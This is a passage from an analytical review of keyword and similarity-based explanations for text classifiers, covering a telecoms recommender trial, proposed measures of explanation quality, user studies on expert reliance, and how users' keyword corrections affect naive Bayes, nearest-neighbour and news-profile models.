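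The system recommended at least eight wrong actions in 23 interactions, which is also hard to reconcile with its test accuracy of 99.1%. At that accuracy, there is about a four in five chance that 23 recommendations contain no errors. The way engineers gave feedback may explain part of the difference. They tended to comment on each of the top few actions the system offered, and when only one action is right, the others must be wrong. The agents mostly commented on whether the explanation supported the correct action. Even so, the trial does not support the idea that the system was almost never wrong in use.

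In two of the agents' cases, the recommendation was only partly right. A job can need two actions, but the collected notes had only one action each, so the system had never seen an example of this. The explanation still gave the agents enough information to work out the complete answer. In another case, the recommended action was completely wrong, but the retrieved explanation helped the agent choose the right one.

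These are the study's best evidence that the explanations were useful, but they don't show that the explanations were faithful. The extra text about the job helped the agent who got the wrong recommendation, but a similar old note with no recommendation might have helped just as much.

The study can't show whether the recommendations or their explanations improved the agents' work, because it had no control condition. No agents worked with the recommendation alone or with the note alone, and nobody measured how long agents took or how many wrong actions they chose. "Task performance" in the 2021 paper means the agents' own rating. The engineers gave their comments to a researcher who had a stake in the system, and people tend to be polite in that situation. Martin withheld the full set of comments because several contained confidential data, so outsiders can't review them all.

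Almost every engineer discussed the words in the explanation, and engineers had much less to say about the sentences, which agents tended to prefer. Martin and colleagues suggest that engineers can supply the context for a bare word from their own experience, as one did when he connected "roof" with the extra drilling. This seems plausible, but the settings also differed. The engineers had time to go through a list word by word, while the agents were trying to get on with their work.

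Both groups could also send in corrections. In 15 of the 23 engineer interactions, the engineer marked words or phrases as missing or irrelevant, and several said this made them more comfortable with the system. The agents were more suspicious. Some told the researcher they thought BT was using the system to audit how they worked, and the correction tool made this worse because it looked to them like a test of whether they understood their job. Martin and colleagues say that this was not its purpose. But BT's engineers write their notes partly for auditing, and managers can use the notes to check performance, so the suspicion had some basis, and explaining why a note resembles five others does not address it.

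### Words that the model ignored

Users understood that the system worked from the vocabulary of the notes, but many thought it simply matched words. Engineers often complained that the list left out important words, and agents also reported missing keywords, though these words had little or no influence on the recommendation. One engineer wanted "leaning" and "tree" on the list. According to Martin and colleagues, the vocabulary excluded "leaning" because it was too generic.

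That explanation is a little puzzling. The vocabulary consisted of the 300 most common stems after stop words were removed, so an ordinary word like "leaning" would normally be excluded for being too rare rather than too generic. Either way, the word could not affect the calculated similarity between any two notes.

The engineer's complaint is therefore a much better objection to the model than to the list, which correctly omitted the word. A leaning pole matters to someone deciding what a job needs, so a system that can't take it into account is missing something. A list of shared words doesn't show this, because a word can be absent for any of three reasons: no neighbour contains it, its score is too low for the top five, or the program always ignores it. The first two depend on the particular note, while the third applies to every note. Greying out the ignored words in the note would have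 shown the engineer which reason applied to "leaning".

During development, the team met every week with future users or their managers, who helped to design the system. Participants wanted to know why the system preferred one action to another. They also thought that an explanation should highlight information that matters to human decision-making, even if it played no part in the classification. Martin and colleagues (2019) call this the most surprising finding of the meetings. Most of the participants who spoke to the question agreed that it was important for trust.

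They were, in effect, asking for a plausible explanation, even if it was less faithful. The request led to a debate about what the explanations were for. The team decided that because the system had to serve people at every level of expertise, it should offer any extra information they needed to understand a note or its classification.

The result was a separate feature that highlights hazards. The developers took a list of hazardous terms from two documents that summarise British and European health and safety guidelines, and the program marks these terms in a note as low, medium or high severity. Users can add terms or have them removed for their own group. For example, engineers who fit fibre in homes might want "optical fibre cabling" removed. Both documents list it because installing a main line without protection can cause permanent eye damage, but these engineers handle it routinely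 and at much lower risk.

This is a sensible way to meet the request. A highlighted word marks something as dangerous under the guidelines, which is true whether or not the word affected the vote, so the highlight implies nothing about the model. Mixing such words into the scored list would be a problem, because an agent would then read "fibre" as a reason for the recommendation, and people would be less likely to question it the more sensible it looked.

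The participants had asked for explanations that followed an expert's way of deciding, so Martin and colleagues chose engineers to judge whether the explanations in the trial did this. A positive rating is therefore a sign of plausibility. Nobody tested whether removing the listed words would have changed the recommendation.

### Scoring an explanation by distance

Collecting opinions from engineers takes time, so Martin and colleagues proposed two measures of explanation quality that a program could calculate. Both assume that a user who needs an explanation lacks a particular piece of information, and that this information has a position among the notes, just as a note does. The best explanation would then be the text closest to that position.

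Meet-In-The-Middle (MITM) assumes that the user wants to know how the query text relates to its neighbours, so it places the missing information halfway between them. Trust-Your-Neighbours (TYN) assumes that the user doesn't understand what the neighbours have in common, so it places it at their average. With *x* for the query text, *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on for the neighbours, *N* for the whole set of them and *e* for the explanation, all written as rows of weights, the definitions are

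$$c(N) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i=1}^{|N|} n_i \qquad\qquad \text{mid}(x,N) = \frac{x + c(N)}{2}$$

$$\text{MITM} = D\big(\text{mid}(x,N),\, e\big) \qquad\qquad \text{TYN} = D\big(c(N),\, e\big)$$

where *D* is the straight-line distance. If the assumptions hold, a lower score means a better explanation.

The two measures can disagree, as an invented case with three words shows. The weights for "pole", "tree" and "cable" are (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the query text, and (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) in two neighbours. The average of the neighbours is (0.7, 0, 0.7), and the point halfway between that average and the query is (0.65, 0.4, 0.35). A sentence that gives equal weight to "pole" and "cable" scores 0.01 on TYN, which is almost perfect, and 0.54 on MITM. A sentence that gives equal weight to "pole" and "tree" scores 1.00 on TYN and 0.47 on MITM. The first sentence does better on TYN because it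 matches what the neighbours share, even though it omits the tree that sets the new job apart. The second, which mentions the tree, does slightly better on MITM.

Martin and colleagues calculated both measures for the summary sentences and compared them with the engineers' ratings. They did this for the sentence about similarities, the sentence about differences, and the average of the two. For the average, the result was the opposite of what they had predicted. The explanations closest to the predicted point tended not to be useful, and most of the useful ones lay at least a certain distance from it.

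In the 2021 paper, Martin and colleagues suggest that this is because the measures are calculated only from the notes. People need an explanation where their understanding of the system differs from how it works, and the notes don't show what they understand. In the thesis, Martin proposes another reason, that an explanation that is too narrowly focused leaves no room for context. It repeats what the query text and its neighbours already contain, so the user learns nothing from it.

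The second account fits the flat-roof output, where the sentence about similarities mostly repeats the start of the engineer's note. But one of the explanations that engineers found useful was very close to the predicted point on almost every measure, so a restatement may sometimes help. The two accounts are compatible, and this data isn't enough to choose between them.

Martin and colleagues still regard their hypothesis as supported, in the broad sense that similarity is related to the quality of an explanation. That is generous, because they had predicted that explanations would be better when similarity was higher, and for the combined measures they were worse.

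The thesis gives more reason for caution. Martin repeated the comparison with notes represented by a Siamese neural network, which learns from pairs of notes to place those of the same class close together. With this representation, lower scores mostly went with more useful explanations, as he had originally expected, most clearly on the measure for the sentence about differences. The combined measures no longer showed any consistent pattern. A third representation, from a network trained on groups of three notes, showed only hints of a pattern.

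So the direction of the result depends on how one turns the notes into numbers. Six measures and three representations gave 18 plots of the same 22 interactions, and Martin judged the patterns by eye. Some patterns would probably have appeared by chance. The recommender that staff used ran on tf-idf, so a measure that works only on the Siamese network's numbers would score the recommender's explanations using a representation it never used.

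Seven of the eight negative ratings went with a wrong action, so a measure that separates useful explanations from useless ones may only be detecting wrong recommendations. One interaction with a very high score on the combined measures was an attempt to explain a wrong action, and Martin suspects that its note had few others nearby. If so, a large distance might be a useful warning about the classification, but it would not measure the quality of the explanation. The measures also score only the sentences, while the engineers whose ratings served as the standard talked mostly about the words.

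*iSee* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024), later work from the same university with a co-author from BT, describes a platform that helps developers combine several kinds of explanation for one system. They argue that a single kind is often not enough even for one user. Someone who asks "why" might first get one explanation and then, to check it, the most similar past cases. To evaluate the result, Wijekoon and colleagues rely on a questionnaire in which users rate what they learned, how useful and engaging the explanations were, and how far the explanations met their needs.

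## Do experts in other fields decide better with keywords in view?

The telecoms trial did not compare people who saw keywords with people who didn't, so it can't show whether keywords lead to better decisions. Keywords would probably help experts in particular, because experts know what the words imply and can take in five of them at a glance, while a newcomer has to go back to the text to find out why each one matters. Experts may also notice when a reason is bad. For example, an experienced planner should distrust a system that recommends a hoist mainly because of the word "customer".

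In a study, quick reading should save time and noticing bad reasons should reduce errors. The telecoms engineers were clearly interested in the words, but people can like an explanation without working faster or making fewer mistakes.

### Quiz experts and novices

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, tested something very close to a keyword-overlap explanation on people with different levels of expertise. The participants played Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears one word at a time, with clues that run from hard to easy, and players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong interruption loses five, so players have to weigh speed against risk.

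Each player had a computer teammate, a word-counting retriever built on Elasticsearch. It used mainly tf-idf to find the most similar Wikipedia page or old quiz question, and offered that document's answer as its guess. The screen could show three kinds of help:

- the ten best guesses, with their similarity scores
- evidence, meaning passages from the documents behind the top guess
- highlights on the words that the question shared with those passages

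Feng and Boyd-Graber randomly switched each kind of help on or off for every question, which gave eight combinations, including no help. They recruited 40 Quizbowl enthusiasts as experts and 40 novices from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After dropping people who had answered very few questions, they had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

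They used a regression that allowed for the player's skill and the question's difficulty to estimate how much each kind of help improved accuracy. The most useful kind was highlights for experts and evidence for novices. Experts did better still with both together, but novices did not, perhaps because they had too much to read at once. Overall, the help made less difference to experts, who may have been more confident in their own guesses.

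Highlights also sped up answers the most in both groups. Novices interrupted much later than experts when they had no help. With it, they interrupted at about the same point in the question as the experts but were right less often. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the novices trusted the computer too much, while the experts could ignore its bad suggestions.

One question, about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, shared the words "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" with a passage about the night Thoreau spent in jail. Three experts who saw the passage answered correctly before half of the question had appeared. Among those who didn't see the passage, the earliest correct answer came after 72% of the question had appeared.

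Experts could also reject a correct guess despite the shared words. Another question described a book with a preface titled "Ad Lectorem", and the computer correctly guessed Copernicus. The retrieved passage contained "book", "preface" and "Ad Lectorem", but it also stated that the preface was not by Copernicus. Three experts rejected the guess and gave a different answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the word "not" confused them, although it had no bearing on whose book it was.

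The experts' gain from highlights may not carry over to a system that recommends a class. When highlights were the only help on the screen, players saw marked words in the question but not the answer the computer had drawn from them. They had no recommendation to check, so the highlights probably helped them read by pointing to the most useful clues. The experts also played against one another while the novices played alone, so differences between the groups may not come from expertise alone.

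### Catching a wrong label

*A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021) tested whether explanations help people reject a program's mistakes. The researchers gave 200 crowd workers plot summaries of films that a program had assigned to two or three genres, and asked whether all the genres were right. Each person judged 40 films, ten with each of four interfaces. In every set of ten, five films had at least one wrong genre. Participants knew that the program made mistakes, but not how many.

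The program used a word-counting classifier for each genre. The plainest interface showed only the summary and the genres. A second added the classifier's confidence in each genre. A third let users click on a genre to highlight the sentences most typical of it, according to the classifier. The fourth offered both confidence and highlights.

| | Neither | Confidence | Highlights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
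| Users' rating of how understandable the system was (1 to 7) | 3.92 | 4.78 | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| Seconds per film | 43.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| Correct decisions | 57.7% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Films with correct genres accepted | 81% | 82% | 80% | 83% |
| Films with a wrong genre accepted | 66% | 67% | 59% | 59% |

(The last row follows from the two above it, since half the films had a wrong genre.)

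Highlights had a large effect on how well people felt they understood the system, but no effect on how long they took. Accuracy rose by only 2.7 percentage points with highlights alone, which was not statistically significant. It was significantly higher than with the plain interface only when people had both highlights and confidence figures. Qu and colleagues suggest that people used the confidence figures to decide how to use the highlights, treating the highlights as a quick check when confidence was high and as a reason to look harder when it was low.

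Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong genres. In one case, the program labelled a film "Crime" and most strongly highlighted a sentence introducing an insurance agent with a problem, probably because of the word "agent". The full sentence is clearly poor evidence of a crime film, but a list of single words would have shown only "agent", which looks like quite a good reason. This result may therefore not hold for keyword-overlap explanations.

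Even with both features, people accepted 59% of the films that had a wrong genre. Qu and colleagues also report that the features helped more with difficult genres. For films labelled "Period Piece", accuracy rose from 38.1% with the plain interface to 51.1% with highlights, perhaps because the sentences taught people what the term means. But this was the only one of 16 genres for which the size of the interface's effect was significantly different. With 16 tests at the usual threshold, at least one such result is more likely than not to occur by chance.

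### Lawyers and customs officers

The participants in the film study had no special knowledge of the task. Research on professionals has focused more on saving time. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other side's request covers, which lawyers call responsive documents. Finding them can mean reading hundreds of thousands of emails. Chhatwal (2019), in *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, argues that showing lawyers the passage behind a classification would make this review much faster and better, and would give them more confidence in the results. The paper's purpose, however, is to show that a program can find such passages.

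Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, tested how often a program picks the same passage as a lawyer. They used 688,294 documents from a finished case. Lawyers had labelled every document, and for each responsive one they had marked the text that justified the label. Mahoney and colleagues removed passages that were very short, very long or hard to locate, which left 23,791 responsive documents to test. They trained a word-counting classifier, cut each document into overlapping pieces of 50 words, and ranked the pieces in several ways.

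One method scored each piece as if it were a whole document. Among the documents the classifier had found responsive, this method's first choice matched the lawyer's passage 33.5% of the time, and one of its first five choices did so 67.2% of the time. Another method scored pieces by the 100 words with the highest weights in the classifier. It did worst, with 16.3% for the first choice and 54.4% for the first five. Mahoney and colleagues point out that it used only 0.5% of the classifier's 20,000 words, so many pieces scored zero. A displayed list of five or ten words would leave out even more.

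They conclude that for at least a third of the documents, a lawyer would need to read only the 50-word piece to see that the document was responsive. But the lawyer doesn't know in advance which third. If the piece contains nothing relevant, he has to keep reading, possibly to the end, to be sure that the document isn't responsive. The experiment didn't have lawyers use the tool, so it didn't measure their speed or accuracy. Four of the five authors work for the consulting firm whose product includes the method.

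A more promising use is finding documents the classifier missed. Mahoney and colleagues trained a classifier to find discussions of manatee protection in the emails of Jeb Bush, the former governor of Florida. One email thread scored 34.82, below the cut-off of 50, because most of it dealt with administrative matters. A passage about boat races in manatee habitat scored 86.95 on its own, and the rest of the thread scored 2.92. A lawyer who saw that passage could correct the classifier's mistake without reading the whole thread.

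Customs officers have a similar problem when they assign products to the thousands of headings in a trade classification. In *Explainable Product Classification for Customs*, Lee, Kim and Kim describe a program that suggests the most likely codes and explains them in a document officers can read. In a test on 5,000 cases covering 925 difficult subheadings, the correct code was among the program's top three suggestions 93.9% of the time. They also ran a user study with 32 customs experts and report that suggestions with reasons can substantially reduce the time and effort of a review.

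The 93.9% describes the program's suggestions, and the finding about the officers concerns time and effort. Neither shows whether officers chose the right code more often, or how much of the saving came from the reasons. IBS's *Explainable Product Classification Model*, a project page from the research group, quotes four favourable comments from officers in the field. One officer says the model made suggestions he or she might have missed, and another says it helped with quick decisions. They praise the suggestions, but none mentions the reasons.

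### An expert's words and a classifier's words

Keywords can help experts catch a bad recommendation only if the keywords behind good recommendations look right to them. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021) compared the words a specialist would choose with those a classifier learned from his decisions, and found almost no overlap.

They studied requests for US government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies can withhold internal advice that officials gave before a decision, so that staff can speak frankly. Somebody has to go through the records and pick out the paragraphs that qualify. Baron, a lawyer with expertise in this law, listed 12 words that he expected to find in such paragraphs:

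option, recommendation, proposal, suggest, suggestion, discuss, discussion, upcoming, alternative, frank, candid, ongoing

He then labelled over 2,000 paragraphs from the White House files of Elena Kagan, who worked there as a lawyer in the 1990s. The researchers trained a linear classifier on his labels. These are the 20 words to which it gave the highest weights in favour of withholding a paragraph:

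option, counter, options, doj, authority, program, increase, splitting, idea, largest, accreditation, language, initiatives, coordinator, vouchers, necessary, targeted, significant, think, action

Only "option" appears on both lists. The lawyer's list worked much less well, although it looks far more sensible and Baron would probably have preferred it if he had judged the two by appearance. Flagging every paragraph that contained one of the lawyer's words found 32% of the paragraphs he later marked as exempt, and 53% of the flagged paragraphs were flagged correctly. The classifier found 80%, and 63% of the paragraphs it flagged were flagged correctly.

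This is a problem for anyone who wants to use plausibility to judge whether a recommendation is right. The word "vouchers" looks odd but may be faithful, like "abov" in the telecoms list.

A lawyer would still have reason to doubt "vouchers", because the classifier probably gave weight to words like "vouchers" and "accreditation" only because of what Kagan happened to be working on. When Baron and colleagues tried the classifier on the files of another White House official, it found only 62% of the exempt paragraphs, and only 47% of the paragraphs it flagged were exempt. The lawyer's keywords found 37% of the exempt paragraphs, and 57% of the paragraphs they flagged were exempt, slightly better than on the old files. The keywords were still worse overall because they missed so many exempt paragraphs, but they depended less on the subject of the files.

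Both the classifier and the lawyer's keywords did poorly on some topics. When the researchers trained the classifier on all the other topics and tested it on the 699 paragraphs about drugs, it scored 25 out of 100 on a measure that combines the two percentages. The lawyer's keywords scored 22, and flagging every paragraph would have scored 52. The classifier did worse than flagging every paragraph on 5 of the 16 topics. An expert who looks at the classifier's list can see that it is likely to have trouble with different files, though he may not be able to tell whether it works on the current ones.

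The comparison is only a rough guide to how experts would judge explanations. The classifier's list comes from one of five training runs and contains the words with the highest weights in the whole model, but an explanation of a single paragraph could list only words that occur in it. Some words on the classifier's list, such as "think" and "idea", make sense once one sees them, though Baron didn't come up with them. Experts may also disagree about what counts as a good reason. When a second lawyer labelled 447 of the same paragraphs, the two disagreed on 75, often because courts had not settled how to treat notes prepared for a public appearance.

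### Agreeing with wrong recommendations

The most serious objection to showing keywords is that they may make people more willing to accept any recommendation, even a wrong one. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 crowd workers.

They first pointed out a flaw in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with a program's recommendations and explanations. But the program was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. In such a study, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the program more often.

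Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the program was about as accurate as the participants. Some people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from a program that was right 84% of the time. Others answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test, with help from a program that was right 65% of the time. Participants earned more for correct answers. Everyone who had the program's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation could highlight the words that most influenced the recommended answer, or highlight words for both possible answers. Some groups saw explanations written by a person instead. Each group had about 100 people.

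On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the program's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the recommended answer also came with highlights. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the recommendation and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining only the recommended answer raised accuracy when the program was right and lowered it when the program was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

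On the beer reviews, 70% of people who had the best human-written explanations found the program useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. On the law questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. These explanations would have done well in a satisfaction survey, although they didn't make people significantly more accurate.

Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce the over-reliance by highlighting evidence for the other answer whenever the program's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They may have become suspicious of a recommendation without knowing the right answer.

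The best reply to the objection is that an expert is more likely to know. This fits the quiz results, in which novices trusted the computer too much and experts did not. The book reviews offer some support too. When the program was wrong about a book, highlights for its recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing confidence alone. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy to judge by themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious errors and learned to rely on the program less, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and it still needs to be tested. Experts may find more of a program's errors obvious.

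The film study seems to show the opposite effect, since highlights there made people agree with the program less often. One difference is that the program was wrong half the time in the film study but only 16% of the time on the beer and book reviews. A person who sees many bad highlights has more reason to become critical. People also had to ask for the film highlights genre by genre, which may have encouraged them to look for mistakes. In an office where the system is nearly always right, staff would have fewer chances to learn what a bad explanation looks like.

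### Misreading the highlights

People may also misread an explanation that correctly shows how important each word was. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from reviews. The red shading behind each word was stronger the more important the word was to a model. In each sentence, participants rated one word's importance to the model from 1 to 7, which they could do just by looking at the shading.

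The researchers assigned the shading at random, so any consistent preference for certain words had to come from the readers. Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in shorter sentences got higher ratings. So did strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that people were partly rating what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

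The effect of word length recurred in a German study with 25 people and in another English study with 60 people that used importance scores from a real model. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it with longer texts from Wikipedia. The effect of positive and negative words did not recur with the real scores, so the evidence for it is weaker, although participants in the German study also wrote comments mixing their own opinions with what the colours showed.

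When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bar charts, word length stopped affecting the ratings. A printed list of words and numbers may also avoid this problem, since it has no coloured areas. Changing the display seems less likely to stop readers from substituting their own opinions. Experts could do this more than the lay people in these studies, because they have firmer views about which words should matter.

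## Can users improve a classifier by correcting its keywords?

Readers' opinions about which words should matter can distort how they read a keyword list, but a system could also learn from those opinions. In 15 of 23 interactions in the telecoms trial, engineers marked words as missing or irrelevant. A correction improves the model only if the program changes how it uses the word, which is much easier with some models than others.

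### Changing one word in naive Bayes

Naive Bayes estimates how likely a word *w* is in a class *c* by counting:

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{w,c} + F_{w,c}}{\sum_x p_{x,c} + \sum_x F_{x,c}}$$

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in the training texts of the class, and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. *p* is a number of imaginary occurrences, usually 1, which keeps the probability above zero for a word that never occurs in those texts. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that lets users change a word's *p* by dragging a bar beside it.

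Suppose the hoist notes and the dig notes contain 1,000 words each, from a vocabulary of 300, and "leaning" occurs three times in the hoist notes and once in the dig notes. Its probabilities are 4/1,300 in hoist notes and 2/1,300 in dig notes, so its weight in favour of a hoist is ln 2, or 0.69. An engineer who considers a leaning pole a strong sign of a hoist job raises the word's *p* for hoist notes from 1 to 7. Its probability in hoist notes becomes 10/1,306 and its weight rises to 1.60. Every other word's weight towards a hoist falls by less than 0.005, because the total for the class has grown from 1,300 to 1,306. The edit therefore has almost no effect on notes that don't contain "leaning".

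The effect of a correction also shrinks as notes accumulate. With ten times as many notes in the same proportions, those six extra imaginary occurrences would add only 0.18 to the weight, instead of 0.91. To prevent this, EluciDebug increases *p* in step with the real counts. If the user removes a word, the program drops it from the vocabulary.

In other linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, a developer can overwrite the word's weight. But if the program then retrains, words that often occur with that word may gain weight in its place. For example, the weight of "flat" may rise after someone deletes "roof".

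### Changing one word in a nearest-neighbour system

Tf-idf weights don't depend on the classes, so the engineer can raise or lower the weight of "pole" but can't mark the word as evidence for a hoist.

The effect of an edit is also hard to predict from the list. In the earlier example with three neighbours, the system recommended digging. If a user marks "pole" as irrelevant and the program sets its weight to zero, the similarities change as follows, assuming the same three notes remain the nearest:

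| Neighbour | Class | With "pole" | Without "pole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hoist required | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| B | dig required | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| C | dig required | 0.54 | 0.22 |

The total for digging falls from 1.09 to 0.46, so the system now recommends a hoist. "Pole" contributed 0.34 to the similarity with A, but removing it lowers that similarity by only 0.02, because the vectors also get shorter, which raises the contribution of "tree" enough to make up most of the loss. The query's similarity to every stored note that doesn't mention a pole rises by 22%, so some of those notes may displace B and C. If the new weight applies to all users, it also changes the results for every later note about a pole, including those the system used to get right.

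If a user added a missing word such as "leaning", the program would have to count it in all the stored notes. If none of them contained it, the ranking would not change.

### What students wanted to change

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, asked 13 students without a computing background to correct a program that sorted emails into four folders. The emails came from an employee of the energy company Enron. The students worked on paper printouts, so they could write any comment they liked, and spent 15 minutes with each of three kinds of explanation:

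- a rule, such as one that files all emails from a certain sender under "Resume"
- up to five words that counted most for the chosen folder, and up to five that counted most against it
- a similar email from the same folder, with up to five important shared words highlighted

| Explanation | Students who found it easiest to understand | Students who liked it best |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 9 | 7 |
| Keywords | 3 | 3 |
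| Similar email | 1 | 3 |

Of the three explanations, the similar email is the closest to a keyword-overlap explanation, but only 4 of the 13 students could use it to predict where the program would put a new email. Nearly all could do so with rules or keywords. This may be partly because the program was a naive Bayes classifier and didn't retrieve old emails to classify new ones. It displayed the training email whose removal would have lowered the folder's score the most, so a student who thought the program had looked up an old email would have misunderstood how it worked. The keyword lists had a problem too, since nobody said anything good about the words that counted against the folder.

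The students made 331 criticisms and suggestions. Of these, 53% were about adding or removing words, and another 12% were about changing a word's importance. Most of the rest could not be addressed by editing a word list. For example, one student wanted the program to recognise a first and last name together, and another wanted it to know that a sender was the company's chairman.

The users were usually right when they disagreed with the program. They disagreed on 28% of the emails and, judging by how the original owner had filed them, were right on 22% of all the emails and wrong on 6%.

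### Two ways of using the same corrections

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, then fed the students' comments on words into a naive Bayes classifier to find out whether the comments would have helped. They used only two of the folders, with 50 emails for training and 371 for testing. They compared the result with a classifier that learned from the students' corrected folders but ignored their comments on words.

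The first method applied the students' feedback fairly directly, deleting any word they had rejected or played down and forcing the words they had promoted to count in favour of the chosen folder. On average, this reduced accuracy by 5% with the comments on keyword explanations and by about 3% with those on similar emails. Stumpf and colleagues found that students often named words the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for the folder of Enron news. In other cases, forcing some weights up made the rest of the model worse.

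The second method, user co-training, treated each student's chosen words as a separate, very simple classifier instead of changing the weights. This classifier put an email in the folder with the most matching words. The program used it together with naive Bayes to sort unlabelled emails, and added the ones it was most confident about to the training set. The method beat the comparison for 11 of 13 students with the keyword comments and 7 of 12 with the similar-email comments, though only the first result was statistically significant.

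The gains were largest where the comparison classifier did worst and so left the most room for improvement. For four of the students it scored below 50%, although putting every test email in the "Personal" folder would have scored 76%.

### Explanatory debugging

In both experiments, the students finished commenting before the program used their comments, so they never saw the effect of a correction. Kulesza and colleagues designed EluciDebug to show that effect immediately. In their approach, which they call explanatory debugging, users correct the classifier by editing its explanation. When a user changes a word in the list, arrows show which predictions became more or less confident. The user can reverse the edit with an undo button.

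Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to teach the program to tell messages about hockey from messages about baseball. The program started with ten labelled messages and about 1,200 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full version. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, so they could only label messages.

| | Full version | Labels only |
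|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Classifier's F1 score, limited word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Classifier's F1 score, all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

(F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. The best possible score is 1.)

On the limited list, which started with the ten words that best separated the two sports, people who could edit words built better classifiers with fewer actions. But when Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results with every word in the labelled messages, the people who had only labelled had the better classifiers. They had labelled almost four times as many messages, and a model that can use all the words learns more from each label. For the same number of actions, the labelling group never did better on either measure. So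 word editing helps most when labels are scarce or slow to produce. In an office where staff already choose an action for every note, labels take almost no extra work.

The gain in understanding is less impressive than it looks. Most of it came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic, on which the full-version group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group 2.8. During the test, only the full-version group could see a list of important words for the new example. They knew how to use such a list, which is useful, but the score doesn't show that they understood the program better without one. Both groups did poorly on questions about the other factor in the predictions, the number of messages in each folder.

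### When editing hurts

The test of the system most similar to keyword overlap had a worse result. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) studied YourNews, which recommended articles similar to those the user had already read. YourNews summarised those articles as a profile of 100 words with tf-idf weights and compared the profile with new articles by cosine similarity. Users could see the profile, delete words from it and add their own, and the recommendations changed at once.

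Ten graduate students collected news on school shootings and on contaminated food, using the editable version for one topic and a version with a hidden profile for the other. Of the articles they selected, 87% were relevant with the hidden profile and 75% with the editable one. They also covered fewer of the main events when they could edit the profile.

After one student removed 15 words and added one, an average of only 30% of the top 20 recommendations were relevant. Two students who worked on the same topic and changed nothing got 94% and 100%. Ahn and colleagues found some evidence that removing a word did about four times as much harm as adding one, but they got that figure by trying different ratios on two groups of five people. Students may also have edited more because their recommendations were already poor. Some seem to have deleted words to get rid of stories they had already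 read, which would lower relevance even if it did what they wanted.

Still, the students didn't seem to notice the harm. They rated the editable version slightly higher overall, though the difference was not significant. Ahn and colleagues suspect the students couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones, in which case instant feedback would not help them correct their mistakes.

In an earlier study of news profiles by Waern, summarised by Ahn and colleagues, editing improved poor or incomplete profiles but usually damaged good ones. This may explain the mixed results. EluciDebug's first ten words came from ten messages, so some were probably there by accident, and people removed seven of the ten on average. YourNews with a hidden profile was already above 90% precision in the second session, so most of what a user could delete was useful. Even an odd-looking word can be useful, as in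 the study of government records.

By this reasoning, engineers' corrections would probably help most with the rarest actions in the telecoms system. But an edit that improved recommendations of a rare action could worsen those of a common one, because the two share word weights.

### Feedback to neural models

Neural text classifiers usually have no single weight for "pole" that a user could change. *LIMEADE* (2020) contrasts transparent models, where a user's advice about particular features can be applied directly, with opaque ones such as deep neural networks. Explanations of opaque models typically come from a second, simpler model built to approximate the first. Lowering the weight of "pole" in that simpler model does not change the neural network. A developer could turn the correction into training examples, for instance by adding copies of notes with "pole" deleted and the class unchanged.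 However, retraining on these may not remove the word's influence and could have other effects.

Researchers are still developing ways for users to give this kind of advice. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) announced a version of an interactive learning program that lets users tell it which features of their examples are significant. The work was part of a European project on how people and AI systems make decisions together.

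### Correcting the list or the model

A program can also respond to a correction by changing only what it displays. In the example with three neighbours, "pole" supplies most of the score for digging. If an engineer crosses it out and the program only hides it, the program still recommends digging but now lists "cable" and "customer" as the reasons, though together they account for about a quarter of the score. The engineer may prefer this list, but it is less faithful than the original. Displaying "leaning" without adding it to the model would be just as misleading, because the word did not affect the recommendation.

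If the program sets the weight of "pole" to zero instead, a list without "pole" is faithful. The new recommendation can still be wrong, and the YourNews results show that a real change to the model can make it worse.

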